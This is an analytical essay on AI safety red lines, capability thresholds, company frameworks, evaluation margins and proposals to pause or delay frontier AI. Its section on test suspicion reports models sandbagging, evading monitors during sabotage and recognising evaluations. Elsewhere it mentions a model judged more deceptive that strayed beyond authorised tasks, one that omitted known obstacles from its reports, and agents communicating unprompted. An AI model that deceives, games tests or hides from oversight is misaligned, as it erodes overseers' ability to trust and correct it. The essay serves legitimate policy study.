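| Critical, lagging indicator | AI produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same | Latest | Fair: a calendar measures time, but nobody has defined a generation |

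The lagging indicator is the easiest to measure because it concerns something that has already happened. OpenAI's example of a generation of models is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at the faster pace instead of about 20. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could develop six or seven generations before meeting the indicator, compared with little more than one in the same six months at the 2024 pace. By then the company would be trying to halt a process that had already produced much stronger models.

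The leading indicator should come sooner, since OpenAI would need such an agent before the agent could transform its research. But the lead time might be only a few weeks, because OpenAI could run many copies of the agent once it exists. It is also unclear how anyone would recognise such an agent, since it might be better than any human at running experiments but worse than most scientists at choosing which ones to run.

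*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 critique, estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the lagging indicator applied. It notes that Anthropic used a twofold speed-up instead of a fivefold one. It also objects that OpenAI has not defined "generational improvement" or "several months", and that the company's GPT-5.5 report listed an outside evaluator for every tracked danger except self-improvement. These gaps are serious, particularly because one of OpenAI's own criteria for tracking a danger is that it can be measured.

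The critique proposes halting development when an independent body finds that a model can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two months. This threshold would be much clearer, but expensive to test, because someone would have to assemble tasks of that length and find out how long people need for them. Like any proxy, it could also mismeasure the danger, since a model might manage long programming jobs without having good research ideas.

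Both Critical indicators remain in the published text, and OpenAI has started to collect evidence relevant to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much its researchers use AI agents, how many experiments they run and how much code they change. More code doesn't necessarily mean better models, but the study also uses an index of model capability. OpenAI could define a generation as a fixed gain on that index, which would make the lagging indicator much easier to check.

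The same month, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement, the first of its released models to do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety reports, praised OpenAI for admitting this, but in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) he doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI has no threshold between High and Critical, so the next step after stronger security is a halt.

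### Early-warning tests and safety margins

If a company discovers a dangerous capability only when a model already has it, building the protections may take months. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore introduced "early warning evaluations", which are meant to detect when a model is approaching a critical level, and promised to run them often enough to get notice before the model reached it.

The distance between the alarm and the critical level is a safety margin. Its size should depend on how fast models improve, how often the company tests them and how long the protections take to build. Suppose that scores on a hacking test rise by 5 points a month, that the company tests every three months, and that protections take four months to build. A model could score just below the alarm in one test, and its successor could score 15 points higher in the next. Models could gain another 20 points while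 engineers built the protections. The alarm would therefore have to be at least 35 points below the critical score, plus an allowance for test error.

If the dangerous score were 80, the company would set the alarm at 45, leaving a margin of 35 points. If progress were twice as fast, the margin would grow to 70 points and the alarm would have to be at 10, which almost any model might reach. Testing every month would reduce that margin only to 50 points, because most of the delay comes from building the protections. When progress is fast, it may be simpler to build them in advance. Google DeepMind (2025) says it already applies some protections before models reach the critical levels.

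This calculation assumes that someone knows the score at which a model becomes dangerous. Because that score is uncertain, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for less advanced developers, uses two scores. If a model falls below the lower one, the developer is confident that it lacks the dangerous capability. The higher one is the developer's best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. Models in between need harder tests, such as Karnofsky's limit evals.

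In the template, developers would set a warning threshold well below the performance of human experts, who scored 79% on one of the suggested tests of laboratory knowledge. That can work for a company whose models are far behind. The leading companies' models have beaten experts on similar questions, so they have already passed such a threshold, and it can't be used to measure how much danger remains. METR would also have a third party approve each large increase in training before it began, based on a forecast that the new model would not become too capable for its protections.

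Companies also need to respond when a test raises an alarm. Under its first framework, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment if protections weren't ready, or take other steps, such as designing more precise early-warning tests. A more precise test is sometimes the right response to a doubtful result, but it also lets a company keep testing until the result improves.

### Reporting precursors before a threshold

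Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposes telling governments about a danger in stages. Its *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous, and groups them into zones by how near they are to a red line. The paper's example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model would presumably have to recognise when people were watching before it could scheme successfully.

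Developers would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as they found it, even before the model's release. The institutes would guard reports more closely the nearer the zone was to the red line, and would warn other institutes that could keep the information secure. Apollo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start working out a common list, which standards organisations could later take over.

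Precursors, like easy biology questions, are better for ruling out a danger than for confirming it. Finding a precursor would be a poor reason to ban a model but a reasonable one to send a report, which is a small burden.

The scheme depends on how complete the list of steps is. A model might reach a dangerous capability by a route nobody listed, or several agents might combine skills that none of them has alone. An incomplete list could still help. A duty to report signs like the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would have given people outside the company a chance to ask what the agents might do next.

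### Do companies move their thresholds?

Critics of these frameworks often object that a company can rewrite a threshold when one of its models gets close to it. Companies have made many changes, and they usually publish their reasons.

| Company and date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion | The harm doesn't meet its definition of severe, and much of the solution lies with society |
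| OpenAI, April 2025 | Moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category for further research | Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and materials are hard to get |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Separated its own commitments from its advice to the industry | The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Announced a revision of its framework | Safeguards need to cover training as well as release |

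AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* gives Anthropic's reason. Both companies had also downgraded self-replication while models were getting better at it.

Some of these reasons are good. For example, a company without access to classified information can't test nuclear knowledge properly. The case for dropping persuasion is weaker. In version 1, a model counted as Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with part of the problem but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. A model with that ability could surely do severe harm, and OpenAI could have kept the threshold for that extreme case.

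GovAI concludes of Anthropic's rewrite that being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises the company wouldn't follow. That is fair, but it concedes much of the objection, because a promise that a company won't keep once it becomes expensive was weaker than it looked when the company made it.

Under its framework, OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more careful than the rival, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. These conditions are sensible for one company, but if every company adopted them, the least careful developer would have a lot of influence over everyone else's standards.

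### How OpenAI handled its first Critical model

GPT-6 Astra is the best test of the objection so far, because it reached a threshold that required a halt. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, and the company released the model two days later.

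OpenAI's threshold for a Critical model was worded the same in September 2026 as in April 2025. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. The published evidence included full attacks on one well-defended browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that two systems are not "many".

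The required response was more flexible than the threshold. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reading of the 2025 text, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out those safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) still described the update as future work. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) connects the rewrite to Astra's approach to the threshold.

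OpenAI stopped some work on Astra but never completely halted its development. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and stopped work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules. Smaller-scale training continued. On the day OpenAI confirmed that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, it also declared the safeguards sufficient, so the model was never officially both Critical and unprotected. Under METR's template, the duty to add protections or halt would have begun 25 days earlier, when OpenAI could no longer rule the capability out.

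The safeguards were still substantial. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at first only selected testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Reaching the "Critical" threshold therefore changed what OpenAI did but did not make the company stop, and OpenAI decided what the threshold required after a model had reached it.

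### Standards that affected a release

On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the newspaper, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

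This is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss to meet its own standard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing releases. But the standard concerned behaviour, not capability, so the case is little evidence of whether OpenAI would stop at a capability threshold. The loss was also limited, because OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The newer model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work.

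Anthropic's biology thresholds were easier to respect. The lower one covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one covers new kinds. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. It released the model with protections, as a tripwire is meant to allow.

In November Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The judgement may well be right, but it let Anthropic avoid the stricter requirements, so it doesn't show what the company would do if the result were inconvenient. Anthropic's response to the lower threshold is better evidence, because the company accepted a burden without proof that the danger was real.

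### When a model suspects a test

All these decisions depend on tests, and a model may perform below its ability in a test. OpenAI tries to prevent this by testing versions that rarely refuse, with the best available tools and settings, and it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. These precautions address poor testing methods, but they may not work against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

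OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to. It could also sometimes evade monitors while carrying out sabotage, though researchers had mostly instructed it to do so, which makes this evidence of ability rather than inclination. OpenAI's framework recommends a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious estimate of what the model could do. But if sandbagging is undetectable, a company can't tell when this rule applies and would have to be cautious about every low score.

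Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That doesn't mean the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, or in any. The figure would also matter less if the model were equally suspicious in ordinary use, because the model then could not behave well only in tests. The most useful figure would be the difference in suspicion between tests and ordinary use.

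The finding still weakens verifiability considerably, because outsiders can have full access to a test and reach the wrong conclusion. Some results remain informative. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, and one that deceives its testers has shown that it is willing to deceive someone. A failed hacking attempt or an honest answer is much weaker evidence of inability or honesty if the model may have changed its behavior because it was being tested.

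In a simulated OpenAI test with tempting security targets nearby, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may be better at recognising a test. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra highly aware of being tested, sometimes without showing it, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness.

Evaluators can look inside a model instead of relying on its answers. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators need this access because models recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI already uses detectors that examine a model's internal activity, but these only help outsiders who can check how well they work.

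Another approach is to study models in everyday use. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo, METR and two other organisations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes discussions with employees, rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. If the assessors can examine records of ordinary internal use, they may see behaviour that a staged test would miss.

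## How far from the harm a line should be set

A clear threshold that companies test for honestly will still do little good if it is set in the wrong place. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about AI systems that automate AI research, and whether anything in this field should count as a red line. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

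Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they split over red lines, and even supporters expected the lines to be hard to put into practice. These counts don't show what AI researchers in general think, so the interviews are more useful for their arguments. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations, and one person identified all the themes in the transcripts.

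Participants worried that precise lines stop matching the danger they are meant to prevent, and doubted that anyone could verify that developers were complying. A scientist at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

The other main objection was about timing. A former company researcher said that a line set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late wouldn't help when people needed it. Another scientist thought any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening.

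Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, and often said so without being asked. One of them wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring, so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed. Reporting has the advantage of working without agreement on where the danger begins. It may also be the only way outsiders would learn that a model exists. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. But whoever receives an alarming report still has to decide whether it justifies stopping, so reporting mostly postpones the question of where to put the line.

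### Precise lines and the danger behind them

Field and colleagues also asked the researchers what would convince them that AI was close to automating AI research. Their answers illustrate the conflict between precision and relevance. The participants did not make the judgements in the last two columns.

| Suggested milestone | How easy to check | How close to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 10,000 lines of code without an error | Fairly easy: engineers can run and inspect the code | Not very: good programmers may have poor research ideas |
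| AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours | Harder: someone has to build such tasks and time people on them | Closer, if the tasks resemble research |
| AI trains a modest language model almost unaided | Easy: it either happens or it doesn't | Unclear: one success may be a fluke |
| AI invents a training method that works on large models | Hard: experts have to judge what is new | Close, and possibly too late |

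Fifteen of the researchers distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. If they are right, a model could cross the coding line years before it could run a research programme, and the line would be a false alarm until then. If ideas are easy for AI, or if a company can try thousands of mediocre ones, the coding line would be about right. A regulator who chooses a precise measure is therefore taking a side in a scientific dispute, perhaps without realising it.

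How precise a red line should be depends on what happens when a model crosses it. A crude measure is good enough to trigger a report, but before a response that costs billions, it would be worth paying for a slower measure that assesses the danger more directly, such as a scientific panel's review of what a model contributed to several months of real research.

### Arguments for and against drawing the line early

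Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, argues for early lines because people may pass the point of no return without noticing. He did not expect a sudden jump between GPT-5 and superintelligence (AI that is far better than people at nearly everything) or a big warning shot on the way. If progress is gradual, each model looks only slightly more dangerous than the last, so there is always a case for waiting to see the next one. A line fixed in advance makes it harder to keep waiting.

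He may have been too pessimistic about warning shots, since the attack on Hugging Face looks like one. But a warning shot helps only if it comes before the point of no return, which isn't guaranteed.

Segerie also gives a good argument against setting a line too early. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released smaller versions first and the full one that November. Segerie thinks it was reasonable, on the evidence of the time, to be very cautious about the next model. But he thinks it would probably have been a mistake to ban models at the level of GPT-3, which came out in 2020 and few people would now call dangerous. OpenAI's caution delayed the full release of GPT-2 by a few months. A ban could have kept useful products from people for years, and those who called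 for it would have found it harder to get a hearing later.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested two partial solutions to this "evidence dilemma": early-warning systems that trigger specific measures when new evidence of a risk appears, and rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that most such arrangements were still voluntary.

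A demand for better evidence can also be a way to avoid acting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that such demands delayed regulation and protected industries in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They conclude that the first AI rules should help people identify and study the risks, and list 15 goals for such rules. That seems the best response to the dilemma, at least for the first steps, because a rule that produces evidence is useful even when the evidence is reassuring. This approach doesn't settle when to take the expensive steps.

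### How early the line has to be

If AI progress is steady, the warning that a line gives can be calculated. METR measures progress by task length, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. Suppose people need 12 months to respond to an alarm, including the time to agree on protections and build them, and task length doubles every four months. Task length will double three times in that period, so the line has to sit at one eighth of the dangerous length. If task length doubles every seven months, it will double only about 1.7 times, and the line can sit at about 30% of the dangerous length. In general, the line should sit at 2<sup>−R/D</sup> times the dangerous length, where R is the response time and D is the doubling time.

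There is evidence for both doubling times. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 through 2025. A company scientist interviewed by Field and colleagues said it had doubled about every four months since 2024, and METR's estimates for models since 2023 are close to that.

If the danger begins with tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, a line meant to give 12 months of warning should be set at 20 hours on the faster estimate and at about 49 hours on the slower one. If a regulator chose 49 hours and progress followed the faster estimate, the warning would be about seven months.

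The figure of 160 hours is only an illustration, and a real regulator could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

| Where the danger really begins | Warning from a line at 20 hours (doubling every 4 months) | Warning from a line at 49 hours (doubling every 7 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 40-hour tasks | 4 months | None: the alarm comes 2 months too late |
| 160-hour tasks, as assumed | 12 months | 12 months |
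| 640-hour tasks | 20 months | 26 months |

A factor of four is two doublings, so the mistake loses eight months if progress is fast and 14 if it is slow. A cautious regulator could guard against it by lowering the line to 5 hours if progress is fast, or to about 12 hours if it is slow. But if the original guess was right, everyone would start paying for protections 8 or 14 months sooner than necessary.

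Measurement adds further error. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had an estimated task length of about 12 hours, but Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Both lines in the example fall inside that interval, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed either one. The top of the interval is about 12 times the bottom, a gap that would take more than 14 months to cover at the faster pace of progress, which is longer than the whole lead time.

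Cotra, who works at METR, explains that its tests contained few very long tasks, that people had often guessed how long those would take, and that the best models could already do most of the shorter ones. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

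The tests may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the task length OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times the figure for Google. Naam had to infer the METR figures from another index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. If the danger depends on how well models do real research rather than tidy test problems, a line set at 20 hours on the test could come far too early.

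Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that was much too conservative. A regulator who set a line to give a year's warning, as the negotiators with Iran did, would have to allow for forecasting errors of more than a year.

### What false alarms cost

Nobody can place a line exactly, so it matters how bad a mistake would be. A response is worthwhile when the expected damage it would avert exceeds the burden it imposes. The expected damage averted is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the damage and by the share of it that the response would prevent.

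Suppose a capability could cause $100 billion of damage. A pause that costs $5 billion and averts half of the damage is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 10%, meaning that fewer than nine in ten alarms are false. A reporting duty that costs $10 million and averts 5% of the damage is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.2%, meaning that fewer than 499 in 500 alarms are false.

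Many harmless models will cross an early line, so the probability that harm will follow any one crossing is low. The probability is higher for a late line. As examples, the table uses 1% for the early line and 30% for the late one.

| | Early line, 1% chance of harm | Late line, 30% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, costing $5 billion | Averts $0.5 billion on average: not worth it | Averts $15 billion on average: worth it |
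| Reporting duty, costing $10 million | Averts $50 million on average: worth it | Averts $1.5 billion on average: worth it, but far less than the pause |

There is a case for making responses stricter the closer a line is to the harm, because crossing an early line is only a weak sign of danger. GPT-2 fits this fairly well, since releasing it in stages was a limited response to a weak warning and a ban would have been more restrictive.

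The result depends heavily on how much damage the capability could cause. At $10 trillion, the same pause would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, and the early line would easily justify it. People who fear human extinction therefore want costly responses much earlier than people who mainly fear expensive cyberattacks. Both groups may be reasoning correctly but disagree about what might happen.

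### When the costly response comes too late

A pause at the late line may avert less than the half of the damage assumed in the calculation, because by then other companies may have similar models or someone may have published the weights. If it averts only a tenth, the pause is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is above 50%, so it would not be justified at 30%. The pause would then be premature at the early line and too late at the late one. There might be a good moment in between, but with errors as large as METR's, a regulator could easily miss it.

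A faster response would help more than a better guess. If governments and developers use the early alarm to draft the rules and build the protections, the final step might take four months instead of 12. In the earlier example, the line for the more burdensome response could then move from 20 to 80 hours if AI improves at the faster pace, and from 49 to about 108 hours at the slower one. A later line produces fewer false alarms, so the early preparation would also reduce the burden of the later response.

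An early alarm only helps if people act on it, and so far they often haven't. The Fudan group announced in 2024 that AI systems could copy themselves, and almost nobody used the time this gave them. OpenAI's staff saw agents talking to one another during a test in June 2026 and let the test continue. If people ignored nine reports in ten, the reporting duty would avert 0.5% of the damage instead of 5%, and it would need a 2% chance of harm to be worthwhile, which is still a low threshold. The bigger loss is that an ignored report doesn't speed up the response.

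An early line probably needs a small but automatic consequence, such as a harder test within a month or a visit from an outside evaluator. The consequence should not depend on whether an official finds the report alarming. Companies' graded thresholds partly follow this pattern, but the companies decide what each step requires.

### A treaty that stops far short of the danger

Another way to deal with not knowing where the danger begins is to stop a long way before it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty that would do this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition with limits on the arithmetic operations used to train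 a model:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, they could do as they liked.

The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the amount at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times the limit to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one on that scale. Anyone who owned more than 16 leading AI chips would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Sixteen such chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

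Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They choose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They argue against waiting to pause later because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require much more intrusive inspections. Delay also lets more chips spread around the world and gives states time to build secret data centres.

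Without other rules, a fixed limit on computing power would get closer to the danger over time. The draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what had taken 27 times as many at the start. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, and inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to enforce this. The draft more or less concedes that this is the least attractive part of the plan, but the limit on computing power would soon be of little use without it.

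They admit that the halt would have other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. The halt might last for decades. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die during a long halt whom AI could have saved.

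A rough calculation can compare the harms and benefits of a halt in lives. About 60 million people die each year. If new AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If the halt also halved the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive, it would, in expectation, save more lives than were lost whenever that risk was above 1.5%. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk at around 10%, which would make the halt clearly worthwhile. Someone who put it at 1% should oppose the treaty. However, the treaty would still allow specialised medical AI, which would prevent some of the deaths counted against the halt, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for the treaty considerably.

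The calculation also depends on the treaty working. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and they acknowledge that the political will for a joint halt does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which again puts a less demanding response first.

### A waiting period before AI builds more AI

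Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes requiring developers who train a model with significantly greater capabilities to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors without any human involvement or understanding. He points out that AI companies have used AI to improve AI for years, in mundane ways such as writing code to filter data, so it is hard to say where the dangerous kind begins. A waiting period avoids this problem because it applies to every major new model, whatever its capabilities.

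A waiting period would probably not slow AI development by much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate its effects using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for.

| Milestone | Delay from a 60 to 90 day wait | Delay from a 14-day wait | Estimate by |
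|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates use the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little confidence. Lifland describes his figures as very uncertain. He also assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. If the rule covered only "significantly greater" capabilities, a developer could improve its models in steps too small to count.

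In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time. A delay of 126 days is about a third of the 12-month response in the example above, though it would still help someone who was nearly ready.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticises Amodei's offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He had written earlier that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour would not be enough, and he now thinks the offer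 amounts to slowing to 85.

The comparison is fair about the uncertainty, since a driver who can't see the edge gains little from reaching it slightly later, but it leaves out competition. Amodei doesn't want to stop because someone worse might get there first. Lifland takes that problem seriously but reaches a different conclusion. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. He thinks safety will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. They therefore disagree largely about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe and whether China would agree to a deal, and a better estimate of where the danger begins would not resolve that.

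The value of a wait also depends on what people do with it. A laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, which lasted eight weeks, would just fit into sixty days if the laboratory and participants were ready in advance, but it would not fit into fourteen. OpenAI took 25 days to go from admitting that GPT-6 Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for hacking to confirming that it had. Outsiders would also need to know that the developer was really waiting, since the forbidden use takes place inside the company. Amodei's plan includes evaluators with roughly an employee's access, who could check this.

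When the 60 or 90 days are over, the developer may use the model unless the agency objects, and the agency would need evidence to justify an objection. It would then face the evidence dilemma again, with less time to resolve it. A law could reverse the default by making the developer wait until the model passed tests chosen by the agency. Developers would then have a strong reason to help make those tests fast and accurate, but if the tests were poor, a two-month delay could become a ban that legislators had not voted for.
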